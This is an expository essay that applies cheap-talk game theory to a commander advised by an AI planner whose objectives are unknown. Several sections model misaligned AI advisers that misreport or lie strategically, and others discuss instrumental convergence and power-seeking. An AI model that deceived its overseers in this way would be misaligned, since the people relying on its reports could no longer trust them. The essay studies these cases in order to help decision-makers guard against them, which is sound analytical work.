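Chakraborty and Harbaugh, in *Persuasion by Cheap Talk*, prove that such a planner can always give her some credible information. Suppose the possible states form a square, divided by a straight line through its center. The planner reports which side of the line the state is on, and she responds with the average of the states on that side. In general, the planner will prefer one of her two responses and will always send the message that produces it. But if the line is rotated by 180 degrees, the two sides trade places, and so do her responses, which reverses the planner's preference between the messages. Her responses change continuously as the line rotates, so at some angle the planner is indifferent between them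 and has no reason to misreport.

For $x=1$ the right line is the diagonal. The planner says which sector needs more, and the commander puts two thirds of the reserve there and one third in the other. This planner cares only about the total, which is the same either way. The commander's expected loss falls to 0.1111.

A planner that cares four times as much about the first sector as the second ($x=1/4$) needs a flatter line. When it plays up the first sector, the decision-maker commits 0.56 there and 0.26 in the second. When it plays up the second, she commits 0.44 and 0.74. Her commitment to the first sector changes much less than her commitment to the second, and the planner values the two responses equally.

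The proof covers any continuous payoff and two or more issues. When the payoff is linear, as here, the planner can also report the exact difference $s_1-s_2$ with $x=1$, because the two parts of any response she might give then add up to 1. This reduces her loss to 0.0833, half of what it was without advice. She learns exactly how the sectors' needs differ, but nothing about how much they need in total.

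### Spoiling the favorite message

Advice can also be credible without comparisons. *Cheap Talk with Transparent Motives* (Lipnowski and Ravid, 2020) allows any set of states and actions. In its leading example, a lawmaker can pass reform 1, pass reform 2 or keep the status quo. Exactly one reform is good, with even odds on which, so there are only two states. The lawmaker will pass a reform only if at least 75 percent sure that it is the good one. A think tank knows which reform is good but doesn't care. Its payoff is 2 if reform 2 passes, 1 if reform 1 passes and 0 if neither does.

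Honest recommendations would not last, because the think tank would switch to always recommending reform 2. Suppose instead that it recommends reform 2 whenever that reform is good and also a third of the time when it isn't. A lawmaker who hears "reform 2" is now exactly 75 percent sure that the reform is good, and is willing to pass it half the time. Recommending reform 2 is then worth 1 to the think tank, the same as recommending reform 1, which the lawmaker always follows. The think tank's advice is now credible because "reform 2" is a less reliable message, which leaves the think tank with nothing to gain by changing its recommendation.

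Lipnowski and Ravid show that this works generally. If a payoff is higher than the adviser gets by staying silent, the adviser can reach it in equilibrium exactly when some way of disclosing information would guarantee at least that much after every message. In the example, full honesty guarantees 1, so the adviser can get 1 in equilibrium, even though full honesty is not itself an equilibrium. They also show that with three or more states, some informative equilibrium always exists, although the information may not change what the decision-maker does.

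### What the commander has to know

Both constructions require knowing the adviser's exact preference, since the commander needs $x$ to draw the line at the right angle. Suppose she assumes $x=1$ and uses the diagonal, while the planner's true value is 0.99. The planner then slightly prefers the response that favors the first sector, so it says "the first sector needs more" in every state. She commits 2/3 and 1/3 every time and loses 0.2222 on average, which is a third more than if she had ignored the planner and the same as she would lose with a large error in $x$.

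The decision-maker could try to allow for her doubt about $x$. This approach worked fairly well when she was unsure of the size of an additive bias, but it does not work at all here. Diehl and Kuzmics proved in 2021 that no informative equilibrium of the Chakraborty–Harbaugh model survives this kind of doubt, and Barton's *Robust Communication* (2022) extends the result to other settings with finitely many actions.

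The proof is short. Let only the planner know $x$, let $x$ be independent of the state, and let no single value of $x$ have positive probability. A uniform distribution between 0.999 and 1.001 would do. Suppose two messages lead to different actions, $a$ and $a'$. The planner prefers $a$ when

$$(a_1-a_1')+x\,(a_2-a_2')>0.$$

The left side is a straight line in $x$, and it can't be zero everywhere because the actions differ. So it is zero for at most one value of $x$, which has probability zero. Every other planner strictly prefers one of the two messages and prefers it in every state. The same holds for every pair of messages if there are more than two. The planner's choice of message therefore depends on $x$ and not on $s_1$ or $s_2$. The commander learns nothing about the sectors from it, so her best response to every message is to commit half of each reserve. That makes $a$ and $a'$ the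 same action, which contradicts the assumption that they differ.

A similar result holds when $x$ has finitely many values. Suppose there are 1,000 equally likely values of $x$ and five messages. The messages lead to at most five actions, which form ten pairs, and each pair can leave at most one type of planner indifferent. So at most ten of the 1,000 types let the state influence what they say, and at least 99 percent say the same thing whatever is happening at the front. The published bound is 20 types because it counts each pair in both orders.

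Barton attributes the fragility to the fact that informing is never the adviser's strictly best policy. An alien planner could send messages that track the state, or send the same messages equally often but at random. It scores the same either way, because its payoff depends on how often the decision-maker takes each action, not on the state in which she takes it. In the equilibria above, it informs her only because it has no reason not to, and almost any private quirk in its preferences gives it one.

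Delegation is even worse for the commander. If the planner's choice is independent of the state, each action it might pick is, on average, no better for her than the one she would pick alone. Letting an alien planner decide is therefore never better than acting without it, whether or not she limits its choices. When $x$ is positive, the planner would commit both reserves in full, and her expected loss would be 0.667. Delegation was her best option under a small known bias, so the fourth standard conclusion fails completely here.

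### Ways around the theorem

The theorem assumes that no exact value of $x$ has positive probability. Chakraborty and Harbaugh had already shown that, when there are two issues, an informative equilibrium usually survives if one exact preference is likely enough. Suppose the commander puts probability 0.9 on $x=1$ exactly and the rest on planners that care more about the first sector. Those planners always say "first", so she discounts that message a little and responds with 0.64 and 0.36. Her loss is 0.1212, not much above the 0.1111 she would have if she were certain that $x=1$. With the probabilities reversed, the advice reduces her loss by only about 0.003. A high probability on one exact weight may be reasonable if a designer typed a weight of exactly 1 into a scoring rule, but training is unlikely to produce any particular exact weight.

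Chakraborty and Harbaugh also find that talk can still convey information when there are more issues than possible motives. With three sectors, the dividing surface is a plane, and she can tilt it in two independent ways, which is enough to make two types of planner indifferent at once. This helps when there are only a few possible motives, but not when there is a continuum of them.

The proof also requires that no two types be indifferent between the same pair of actions. Linear payoffs meet this condition because $x$ fixes the slope of the planner's indifference lines. The theorem would not apply to a family of objectives that all gave equal scores to the same two actions, but it is hard to see why unknown objectives would all do this.

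The most practical exception is a planner that ignores small gains from deviating. If $x$ lies within 0.01 of 1, always saying "first" gains the planner at most $0.01/3\approx0.0033$ over reporting honestly, on a total payoff of about 1. A planner that ignored gains of that size would still report honestly, so the theorem applies only to planners that pursue them. Chakraborty and Harbaugh give a related result for the standard model with a very large known bias in both sectors. Such a planner is nearly state-independent, and even a tiny penalty for lying keeps its comparisons honest.

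### A trace of concern for the outcome

A cost of lying makes the planner's payoff depend on the state, if only slightly. So does a trace of concern for the commander. Suppose the planner subtracts $\lambda$ times her loss from its own payoff, and $x$ is private and uniform between 0.98 and 1.02. If her two responses mirror each other, as on the diagonal, the planner says "first" when

$$s_1-s_2>\frac{x-1}{2\lambda}.$$

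If $\lambda$ is large compared with her doubt about $x$, the right side is close to zero and the report is nearly honest. If $\lambda$ is small, the right side is usually outside the range that $s_1-s_2$ can take, and the planner sends the same report in every state.

| Weight $\lambda$ on her loss | Planners whose message ever depends on the state | Her expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | 0.1667 |
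| 0.001 | 10% | 0.1665 |
| 0.005 | 50% | 0.1632 |
| 0.01 | all | 0.1528 |
| 0.1 | all | 0.1122 |

The planner's concern for her can thus be a small part of its objective and still make its comparisons almost as good as if she knew $x$. That concern only has to outweigh her uncertainty about the rest of the objective. If $\lambda$ is even slightly negative, the planner says "first" mainly when the second sector needs more, and the equilibrium collapses. Barton proves more generally that when an otherwise state-independent adviser is even slightly opposed to the decision-maker, and she knows it, talk never moves her away from an action she might have taken without it.

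Barton then asks which kinds of slight state-dependence make which equilibria robust. The test uses a graph with a dot for each state and each message, and a line from each state to each message the adviser sends in it. If the lines form a closed loop, no kind of slight state-dependence makes the equilibrium robust. If they don't, the adviser's small concerns still have to favor the right message in the right state. In the think-tank example, with lawmaker payoffs of 3 for the status quo, 4 for the good reform and 0 for the bad one, switching the message from "reform 1" to "reform 2" raises the lawmaker's payoff by 3.5 if reform 2 is good and lowers it by 2.5 if it isn't. A think tank with a little sympathy for the lawmaker therefore leans toward "reform 2" in exactly the state where the equilibrium requires it to.

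An adviser's sympathy for the decision-maker can also prevent informative advice. In another of Barton's examples, an insurance salesperson knows whether a customer needs no extra cover, a partial policy or a full one, and earns most on the full policy. If the salesperson is indifferent to customers' welfare, an informative equilibrium exists. Customers who need the full policy hear the pitch for it, but so do some who need nothing, so buyers accept it only some of the time. Everyone else hears the pitch for the partial policy. This equilibrium fails if the salesperson cares even slightly about customers. Buying the full policy instead of the partial one does more harm to a customer who needs no extra cover than to one who needs partial cover. A caring salesperson is therefore more willing to pitch the full policy to the customer who needs partial cover, while the equilibrium requires more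 willingness to pitch it to the one who needs none. The only remaining equilibrium is babbling, in which the pitch tells customers nothing about what they need, although both sides would have done better with the informative one.

It is safer to assume that a more sympathetic adviser will be more informative when the actions are amounts, the decision-maker's best response moves up or down step by step, and higher messages come from higher states. The commander's choice of a share meets these conditions. If she were choosing between different operations, she could not assume that a planner with a little goodwill would be more informative than one with none. An aversion to lying is not a complete solution either. Barton finds that it preserves only the simplest equilibria, in which either only one message is ever a lie or the adviser lies in only one state.

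*Robust equilibria in cheap-talk games with fairly transparent motives* (Steg, Garashli and colleagues, 2023) gives a more encouraging result. It keeps the adviser's preference public but lets it depend slightly on the state. With two states, however small these changes are, an equilibrium that gives the adviser its best possible payoff always survives some range of them. In the think-tank example, the adviser's equilibrium payoff could be anything from 0 to 1, and only the two extremes survive. To get 1, the think tank can sometimes admit outright that reform 1 is good, so it has to be indifferent in only one state. The payoffs in between require indifference in both states, and the lawmaker's three actions are too few to allow that. Only the payoffs available from babbling survive *every* small change.

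This helps the commander less than it may seem to, because the decision-maker in their model still knows the adviser's preference exactly. Only the economist who writes down the model is unsure of it.

### Would an AI's goals be alien in this sense?

The planner's goal can have nothing to do with the commander's and still not be alien. Suppose the planner wants only to compute digits of pi, and the machines it runs on are in the threatened sector. Then both the planner and the commander want more troops there when the attack is heavier.

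The thesis of *instrumental convergence* holds that such overlaps are common, because very different final goals favor the same means, such as survival and resources. The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the thesis its best-known form, and Alexander Turner and colleagues (2021) turned a version of it into theorems about randomly drawn rewards. For example, suppose three outcomes are possible, and a planner's goal gives each an independent random score from the same continuous distribution. One action leads to the first outcome, and another keeps the other two open. Each outcome is equally likely to score highest, so two thirds of all goals favor the second action. If that action kept nine outcomes open instead of two, nine tenths of goals would favor it. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) separates versions of the thesis by strength, from a tendency that is more likely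 than not, as in this example, to one that is almost certain.

A tendency shared by most goals does not by itself make advice informative. Suppose a decision-maker advised by an AI planner faces an attack that is equally likely to be heavy or light, and she should commit her forces only if it is heavy. If committing always leaves the planner more options, it is better for two thirds of the planner's possible goals in both cases. She can predict the recommendation fairly well, but it tells her nothing about the attack. Now suppose instead that the planner's machines survive a heavy attack only if she commits, while in a light attack they are safe anyway and committing burns fuel the planner could use. Committing is then better for two thirds of goals when the attack is heavy and one third when it is light. A recommendation to commit raises her probability of a heavy attack from 1/2 to 2/3,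 and if she follows the planner's advice she is right two times in three. The advice is useful even though the planner's goal is unknown and unrelated to hers, because the action that serves most of its possible goals in each kind of attack happens to be the one she should take.

In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow doubts that random goals agree this much. For any two acts with different expected consequences, infinitely many possible sets of desires favor each one. When Gallow draws desires at random, a rational agent leans toward acts that leave less to chance, toward keeping its present desires, and toward acts that allow more choices later. It has no general tendency to seek survival, resources or better technology. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* disputes even the tendency to keep present desires, arguing that rationality does not require an agent to preserve its goals.

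Gallow also distinguishes what would be useful to have from what is worth pursuing. A billion dollars would help most people with their plans, but few try to get it because they would have to give up too much. This is a good reply to predictions about what an AI will *do*, but a weaker one to predictions about what it will *recommend*, because an adviser in a cheap-talk game gives up nothing by making a recommendation. A planner that would be even slightly better off with the reserve committed has reason to recommend committing it, if it expects her to listen.

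Some of the disagreement also comes from whether one compares whole plans or first steps. If nine of ten complete plans begin by securing supplies, and a random goal is equally likely to rank any of the ten first, then the top-ranked plan begins with supplies for 90 percent of goals. Comparing plans two at a time would miss this, because no plan beats any other more than half the time. How many real decisions look like this is an empirical question.

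If random goals did not agree at all, half would favor committing when the attack is heavy and half when it is light. The planner would then be fully alien, and the commander should ignore it. Gallow's third tendency is enough to change that, provided the planner's later choices depend on the commander getting this decision right. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, argues that neither the informal arguments nor theorems like Turner's establish convergence strongly enough to support the case for existential risk. That may well be right, but the commander needs much less convergence, because even a modest correlation between what suits the planner and the correct action is useful to her. If most goals instead do better when she errs, she learns nothing, just as with a planner that is slightly opposed to her.

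Gallow assumes that an AI's goals are drawn at random only for the sake of argument, and notes that a system trained for a task seems more likely to end up with the goal of doing that task than with some arbitrary goal. A planner trained on battles where commanders were content with the results probably has at least a small positive $\lambda$. *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* (2026) accordingly treats convergence as a conditional claim and looks for signs of it in successive training checkpoints of the language model OLMo-3. The commander would need to measure how the planner's preferred actions change with the state, compared with how much they vary for reasons she can't see. She would also need the planner to share her estimate of both, because its messages depend on how it expects her to interpret them.

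## What if the two do not share a prior?

So far the commander and the planner have agreed on two sets of probabilities. The first is about the world. Before the reconnaissance data came in, both thought every value of the right share was equally likely. The second is about what the planner wants. The commander's odds on this were correct, and the planner knew them. Either agreement can fail without the other. The commander may judge the front exactly as the planner does but be wrong about what it is trying to achieve, or she may know its aims but find that it started with a different belief about how often large attacks happen.

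### What a shared prior does

A shared prior over the state lets the commander work out what a message means. With a bias of 0.12 and a uniform prior, the planner said "high" for every share above 0.26, and she committed 0.63 in response. Suppose she instead thinks large attacks are less likely than small ones, with a probability density that falls linearly from 2 at $s=0$ to 0 at $s=1$. A planner that knows this expects smaller commitments from her, so in the two-message equilibrium it says "high" for every share above 0.11. She commits 0.05 after "low" and 0.41 after "high".

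Now suppose the adviser wrongly believes that the planner's prior is uniform, and she doesn't realize this. The adviser says "high" when the share is above 0.26, but she takes this to mean "above 0.11" and commits 0.41. If all shares really are equally likely, her expected loss is 0.0735, about twice the 0.0352 she would lose if they shared the uniform prior. She still does better than by acting alone on her own prior, which would give an expected loss of 0.1111. An adviser that knows that it doesn't know her prior may hedge. Kosterina (2022), in *Persuasion with unknown beliefs*, finds this for a sender that chooses its disclosure rule in advance and judges each rule by the receiver's prior that would be worst for the sender.

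A shared prior also limits how two people can disagree. In *Agreeing to Disagree*, Aumann (1976) proved that if two people have the same prior and their current probabilities for some event are common knowledge, those probabilities must be equal. This holds even if they have seen quite different evidence.

To prove this, let $A$ be the event and $P$ the most specific fact that is common knowledge between them. $P$ divides into pieces, each of which is one body of evidence the first person might have. Her probability for $A$ is common knowledge, so it is the same number, $q_1$, in every piece. Averaging over the pieces gives $p(A\mid P)=q_1$, where $p$ is the prior. The same argument for the second person gives $p(A\mid P)=q_2$, so $q_1=q_2$.

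Aumann illustrates this with a coin of unknown bias. Both people start from a uniform prior on its chance of landing heads, and each privately sees one toss. One sees heads and puts the chance of heads on the next toss at 2/3, while the other sees tails and puts it at 1/3. Once they exchange these numbers, each can infer the other's toss, and both move to 1/2. If neither knows how many tosses the other saw, 2/3 could reflect one toss or several, and they may need more rounds of exchange. Aumann's result implies that the exchange continues until their numbers are equal.

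If the two have different priors, $p_1$ and $p_2$, the same steps give $q_1=p_1(A\mid P)$ and $q_2=p_2(A\mid P)$. Any disagreement that is common knowledge is then exactly the disagreement their priors imply about $A$ given the public facts. This supports the view in *Common Knowledge and Disparate Priors* that it is wrong to suppose "anything can happen" without a common prior.

But the commander loses a useful warning sign. Suppose she and the planner repeatedly exchange probabilities of a heavy attack, and it stays at 70 percent while she stays at 40. If she knew they shared a prior, she could conclude that the planner was misreporting or that one of them had made a mistake. If she doesn't know that, she can't rule out that the planner is honest and started from a different prior.

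### Does rationality require a common prior?

The economist John Harsanyi argued that rational people share a prior. He reasoned that people who have always had the same information have no rational basis for different probabilities, so every difference in belief comes from a difference in evidence. Aumann notes that the agreement theorem might count against this view, since people who respect each other's opinions often disagree strongly. These disagreements aren't conclusive evidence, because each person may think the other has made systematic errors in reasoning.

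Morris (1995), in *The Common Prior Assumption in Economic Theory*, asks why economists accept that people have their own utilities but not their own probabilities. Leonard Savage's standard theory of rational choice derives both separately for each person. Two people can differ in their aversion to risk without either being irrational, and the theory gives no more reason to require them to share prior probabilities. *A Note on Bayesian Rationality and Correlated Equilibrium* (2015) quotes Savage as allowing that two reasonable people may have different degrees of confidence given the same evidence. It also quotes Aumann, who generally supports the common prior assumption, as conceding in 1987 that the assumption does not follow from the Bayesian approach alone.

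Hanson (2006) defends common priors by arguing that Bayesians who agree enough about the origins of their priors must have the same priors. If people agree that some process gave each of them a prior, and that differences between those priors have nothing to do with which events are likely, they have no reason to favor their own.

This argument is hard to apply to the planner because its starting beliefs came from training. They might differ from hers partly because it trained on a century of battle reports containing evidence she has never seen, or because it trained on simulations with a faulty combat model. She would need to know how much of each went into its training before she could say whose starting beliefs were better.

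Morris seems right that rational agents need not share a prior. Assuming that they do may still be a fair approximation for two people with similar educations. A commander has much less reason to assume that she shares a prior with a planner whose training she didn't observe.

### A wrong belief about the adviser

A mistaken belief about the adviser can do more damage than a mistaken belief about the front. Suppose an attack will come from the north or the south, with even odds. The commander gains 1 if she defends the correct side, loses 1 if she defends the wrong one, and gets 0 if she keeps the reserve where it is. The planner knows the answer. With probability $\alpha$, the *alignment probability*, it shares her objective and tells the truth. Otherwise it names the wrong side. Following its advice is worth

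$$\alpha\cdot 1+(1-\alpha)\cdot(-1)=2\alpha-1.$$

If she believes that $\alpha=0.95$, she expects 0.9 from following the advice. If $\alpha$ is really 0.4, she gets $-0.2$ on average and would have done better to abstain. (Any particular planner is either aligned or not, so "really 0.4" means that the process that built it produces aligned planners 40 percent of the time.)

If both parties had known that $\alpha$ was 0.4, she would have lost nothing. She would not have simply followed the advice, and she could not have gained by always doing the opposite, because a misaligned planner would then have told the truth. In equilibrium, a misaligned planner lies five times in six, so the advice is right exactly half the time overall and is worth zero. With a shared and correct belief, advice in this game is worth $2\alpha-1$ or zero, whichever is larger. The loss of 0.2 comes entirely from her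 error about $\alpha$. The guarantee that listening cannot hurt doesn't rule out this loss, because it applies only to her expected payoff under her own beliefs.

With these payoffs she can be quite wrong about $\alpha$ without harm, because following the advice yields an expected gain whenever the true value is above one half. The margin for error shrinks as the loss from defending the wrong side grows. If that loss is 9 instead of 1, following the advice yields an expected gain only when $\alpha$ is above 0.9. If she believes $\alpha$ is 0.95, she expects to gain 0.5, but if it is actually 0.85, she loses 0.5 on average.

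### Honest experts with unfamiliar outlooks

Differences in beliefs about the world matter even when the adviser's objective is the same as the decision-maker's. Suppose the state is a number $\theta$, such as the strength of the coming attack, and the planner's prior for it is normal with mean $\mu$ and variance 1. It then sees a noisy signal $x$ of precision $\pi$, meaning that the noise has variance $1/\pi$. Its best estimate is

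$$y=\frac{\mu+\pi x}{1+\pi}.$$

If the commander's prior mean is lower than the planner's by $d$, her estimate from the same signal would be lower by $d/(1+\pi)$. So a known difference in priors works like a bias between parties who want the same thing. Sethi and Yildiz (2009) note in *Public Disagreement* that some information then goes uncommunicated, as in Crawford and Sobel's model. The bias shrinks as the planner's data improve.

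In Sethi and Yildiz (2016), in *Communication with Unknown Perspectives*, the experts report their estimates honestly, but listeners don't know their prior means, which the model calls their *perspectives*. A listener who hears $y$ can't tell how much of it came from $x$ and how much from $\mu$. If $v$ is the precision of her belief about the expert's perspective, the noise in what she learns about the state has variance

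$$\frac{1}{\pi}+\frac{1}{\pi^2 v}.$$

The first term measures how much the expert doesn't know, and the second measures how uncertain she is about the expert. She therefore has to choose between experts who know a lot and experts she understands.

Suppose the commander can consult a staff officer with $\pi=1$, whose perspective she knows exactly, or a planner with $\pi=2$. The officer's estimate has noise of variance 1. If her uncertainty about the planner's perspective has variance 4 ($v=0.25$), the planner's estimate has noise of variance $0.5+1=1.5$, so she should ask the officer even though the planner knows more. If the planner had $\pi=20$, the variance would be $0.05+0.01=0.06$, and its unfamiliar perspective would hardly matter.

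With enough data, updating removes the effect of an honest expert's prior on its estimate, so a difference in priors matters less when the adviser is very capable. But the commander has to know how good the planner's data are, and the model assumes this by making the experts' precision public. A planner with a strong prior and little data could sound just as confident as one with a weak prior and a lot of data.

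Listening also teaches her about the expert's perspective, but a very well-informed expert reveals little of it. If her own signal has precision $\pi_0$, hearing one estimate raises $v$ by

$$\frac{1+\pi_0}{\pi\,(1+\pi_0+\pi)}.$$

With $\pi_0=1$, a case in which the planner has $\pi=2$ adds 0.25. A case with $\pi=20$ adds about 0.0045, so a commander would need 55 such cases to learn as much. A commander who has worked with the planner only where data were plentiful has therefore learned almost nothing about how it behaves where data are scarce, which is where its prior matters. If she later found out the true state each time, the gap would shrink from a factor of 55 to a factor of ten.

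Sethi and Yildiz show that these effects can become permanent. When listeners are initially unsure enough about experts' perspectives, each may settle on a few familiar experts and stop consulting the rest, even when the others know more. If precision always lies between $a$ and $b$, this can happen whenever the initial $v$ is below $a/(b(b-a))$. The threshold is 0.5 for a range from 1 to 2 but about 0.003 for a range from 1 to 20, so a wide enough gap in expertise outweighs almost any initial unfamiliarity.

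More conversation does not always help. In *Public Disagreement*, people honestly announce their estimates, hear everyone else's, and revise until nothing changes. Suppose two people both have a prior mean of 0 but don't know that they agree, and each thinks the other's prior mean was drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. Their signals, with noise of variance 1, are 1 and −1. They first announce 0.5 and −0.5. Each then allows for the chance that the other's estimate reflects an unusual prior, so they move only to 0.2 and −0.2 and stay there however long they talk. If they had known their priors were the same, both would have moved to 0.

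The outcome changes if the priors are correlated. Each person then reveals their own prior by how they react to the other's first announcement, and in the two-person model all the information has been revealed by the end of the second round. A planner that learned from human writing probably has a prior correlated with the commander's. But the result requires both parties to know the correlation and report exact numbers. Sethi and Yildiz point out that when reports are noisy, a weak correlation leaves much of the information private.

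### Rival readings of the same reports

In these models everyone agrees on how a signal relates to the state. But an adviser may have more influence by telling the decision-maker how to read evidence that both can see. Bauch and Foerster (2024), in *Strategic communication of narratives*, model this as cheap talk. Both parties have the same prior over the state and see the same data, but only the adviser, whose bias is known, knows which process generated the data. The decision-maker knows that the true process is on a finite list but has no probabilities for the processes on it.

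For example, suppose reconnaissance watched a road for four nights and found heavy traffic on three. Let $s$, the share of the reserve the sector needs, also be the chance of heavy traffic on a night that reflects the enemy's plans. On any other night, heavy and light traffic are equally likely. The commander thinks one of three readings is correct:

| Reading | Best commitment if she knew it was true |
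|---|---|
| The three busy nights were a decoy, and only the quiet one counts | 0.33 |
| All four nights count | 0.67 |
| Fog hid the traffic on the quiet night, and the other three count | 0.80 |

A planner with a bias of 0.12 won't always reveal which of the three explanations is true. If all four nights count, it wants 0.79, so it would claim there had been fog. If the busy nights were a decoy, it wants 0.45, which is closer to 0.33 than to either alternative, so it reports the decoy. It therefore sends one of two messages, "decoy" or "not a decoy". As in Crawford and Sobel's model, the adviser reveals a range, but here it is a range of explanations.

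After "not a decoy", two readings are left, and her choice depends on how she handles them. If she adopts the one that fits the data better, she chooses fog and commits 0.80. If she thought the two equally likely beforehand and updates by Bayes' rule, she commits 0.76. If she minimizes her expected loss under whichever reading makes it larger, she commits 0.71. For all three kinds of rule, Bauch and Foerster find an equilibrium with exactly N distinct actions, for every N up to some maximum.

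They also compare this decision-maker with a naive one, who adopts any explanation that fits the data better than the one she started with. Whatever the true process is, the adviser does at least as well with the naive decision-maker as with the suspicious one. The decision-maker herself sometimes does better by being naive, because suspicion can prevent communication that would have helped both. The model assumes that the true explanation is on her list and that she knows the adviser's bias. Both assumptions may fail with an AI whose objective is unknown.

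### How much talk would it take to agree?

Perhaps the commander and the planner could simply talk until their beliefs matched. Nayebi (2025), in *Barriers and Pathways to Human-AI Alignment*, works out how many messages this takes for honest parties with different priors. Two parties agree, in this sense, when their expectations of some quantity differ by at most $\varepsilon$ with probability greater than $1-\delta$. If there are $D$ possible states, they need at most on the order of

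$$D+\frac{1}{\varepsilon^2\delta^2}$$

messages. With a common prior, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson had shown in 2005 that about $1/(\delta\varepsilon^2)$ are enough, however many states there are.

The extra term comes from finding a prior that both parties can use. As long as they disagree, some message will eventually rule out a state that one of them had thought possible. They continue until their remaining beliefs are consistent with some common prior, which in the worst case means going through the states roughly one by one. If the situation at the front consists of 20 yes-or-no facts, $D$ is about a million. With $\varepsilon=\delta=0.1$ and ignoring constant factors, the bound is about 1,000 messages with a common prior and more than a million without one.

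These are upper bounds, so a cleverer method might do better. Nayebi (2026), in *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment*, also gives lower bounds for $N$ parties who have to agree on $M$ questions. For some priors, every method needs on the order of $MN^2\log(1/\varepsilon)$ bits. For a narrower class of methods, in which each bit shifts the parties' beliefs only gradually and they first construct a common prior in a standard way, the bound rises to

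$$MN^2\big(D\nu+\log(1/\varepsilon)\big),$$

where $\nu$ measures how far apart the priors are. The number of states thus matters in proportion to the initial disagreement, and drops out when there is none.

Nayebi's results are far worse for parties with limited computing power, with running times exponential in $D$. Even for two parties with a common prior and very loose standards of agreement, the bound exceeds the number of atoms in the universe. That bound applies to a method that makes limited reasoners almost indistinguishable from perfect ones, so we can infer little from it about how long a practical discussion would take.

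For the commander, the more serious limitation is that all parties in the model report their expectations honestly. Nayebi presents this as a best case and expects strategic misreporting to make agreement harder. The parties also count as agreeing whenever their expectations are close, even if those expectations are wrong.

### Where would a prior over advisers come from?

A Bayesian might reply that the commander just needs a prior wide enough to give some probability to every kind of planner, whether aligned, biased, alien or hostile, and to every outlook it might have. Her prior would then include the truth, and the theorem about listening would apply.

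But in the north-or-south example, her first decision depends only on her average value of $\alpha$, and she still needs some basis for that average. A commander who is sure that $\alpha$ is 0.95 and one who thinks it equally likely to be anywhere from 0.9 to 1 both follow the advice and expect to gain 0.9. A commander with a very wide prior that averages 0.7 also follows it, and if the true value is 0.4, she loses the same 0.2 as the others. A wide prior does let her change her mind later, since she can't learn that $\alpha$ is 0.4 if she gave that value no probability.

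If she has no record of similar planners, she might treat all possibilities as equally likely, but then $\alpha$ depends on how she lists them. It is 0.5 if the possibilities are "shares my objective" and "does not", but 0.01 if she lists 100 objectives that training might have produced, one of which is hers. She could ask the planner, but its answer would be more cheap talk.

She could also ask people who study such systems. Suppose three of them see the same evidence and put $\alpha$ at 0.3, 0.6 and 0.95. If Savage and Morris are right, all three may be reasonable. The first would ignore the planner, the second would expect to gain 0.2 by following it, and the third would expect to gain 0.9. The commander could average their numbers, but the weights would be another prior she has no evidence for. If she judged each option by its worst expected payoff across the three, she would abstain,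 because following the advice is worth $-0.4$ at $\alpha=0.3$.

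## How far should advice be followed if the worst is assumed of the adviser?

The commander still has no prior over planners that she can defend, and the hardest part to specify is what a planner that doesn't share her objective would say. *Robust Trust* (Dworczak and Smolin, 2026) shows how to use advice without specifying that. In its model, with a known probability $\alpha$, the adviser is *aligned* and reports its true belief about the state. Otherwise it is *misaligned* and can send any message. The decision-maker assigns no probabilities to a misaligned adviser's messages and assumes the worst.

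She scores each rule $\sigma$ for turning messages into actions by its *worst-case payoff*,

$$V(\sigma)=\alpha\,E_{\text{honest}}[u]+(1-\alpha)\,\min_{\beta}E_{\beta}[u],$$

where $\beta$ runs over every way in which a misaligned adviser could choose its messages, and she adopts the rule with the highest score. She still uses probabilities for the state and for what the adviser is likely to have learned. She does without them only for the misaligned adviser's behavior.

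Since the commander can still ignore every message, the best rule scores at least as well as acting alone. So a version of the third standard conclusion, that listening cannot hurt, holds even when she has no idea what a misaligned planner wants, as long as she knows $\alpha$.

### Why extreme reports count for less

Suppose an attack is equally likely to be heavy or light. A heavy attack ($s = 1$) calls for the whole reserve, and a light one ($s = 0$) calls for none. The commander can commit any share $a$ of the reserve and loses $(a-s)^2$, so she does best to commit a share equal to the probability she assigns to a heavy attack. The AI planner has informative but rarely conclusive data, and it reports a probability of a heavy attack.

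If she takes every report at face value, a misaligned planner that thinks a heavy attack unlikely can report 1, and she will commit everything. If she never commits more than 0.7, the same lie does far less damage. She loses nothing from the cap when an honest planner believes 0.6, and very little when it believes 0.75.

Dworczak and Smolin prove that every optimal rule amounts to a limit of this sort. The *trust region* is the set of reported beliefs that she accepts as reported and combines with her own information by Bayes' rule. When the planner reports a belief outside the region, she acts as if it had reported the belief on the edge whose best action would lose her the least if the original report were true. Economists call this loss the *Bregman distance*. With two states the region is an interval, so she *clips* the report to the nearer end.

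She answers a suspicious report of 0.95 by committing 0.7 instead of ignoring it and committing 0.5. A misaligned planner can already get 0.7 by reporting 0.7, so this answer gives it no new way to hurt her, and if the report is honest, 0.7 is much better than 0.5.

The commander also has no reason to abandon the rule after hearing the planner's report. Dworczak and Smolin show that an optimal rule can also be a Bayesian's best response to one particular misaligned adviser. Given how this adviser lies, a Bayesian who hears a report outside the region should hold exactly the belief on the region's edge. Their existence proof covers cases with finitely many beliefs and private signals. Delegation, in contrast, worked only if the commander committed to not overruling the planner.

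If the decision-maker assumes the worst of the planner, she learns its moderate beliefs exactly, but when its beliefs are extreme she learns only which end of the range it is pointing to. A planner with a known bias could tell her only which of a few broad cells the state was in.

With more than two states, the region is still connected, but she may trust two beliefs without trusting the ones directly between them. This is because the harm a misaligned adviser could do with those intermediate reports might outweigh the good an honest one would do.

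### How likely must honesty be?

Below some value of $\alpha$, the trust region shrinks to her prior and she may as well not ask. To find that value in a simple case, suppose the attack will come along one of $N$ equally likely routes and the planner knows which. An aligned planner names it. A misaligned planner names one of the other routes at random. When the planner names a route, the probability that it is the right one is $\alpha$, and each of the others has probability $(1-\alpha)/(N-1)$. The message is worthless if these are equal:

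$$\alpha=\frac{1-\alpha}{N-1},\qquad\text{so}\qquad \alpha=\frac1N.$$

If $\alpha$ is below this threshold, a misaligned planner can make its messages worthless by occasionally telling the truth. Above it, the named route is more likely than any other to be the right one, even if a misaligned planner always lies. The threshold is 1/2 with two routes and 1/20 with twenty.

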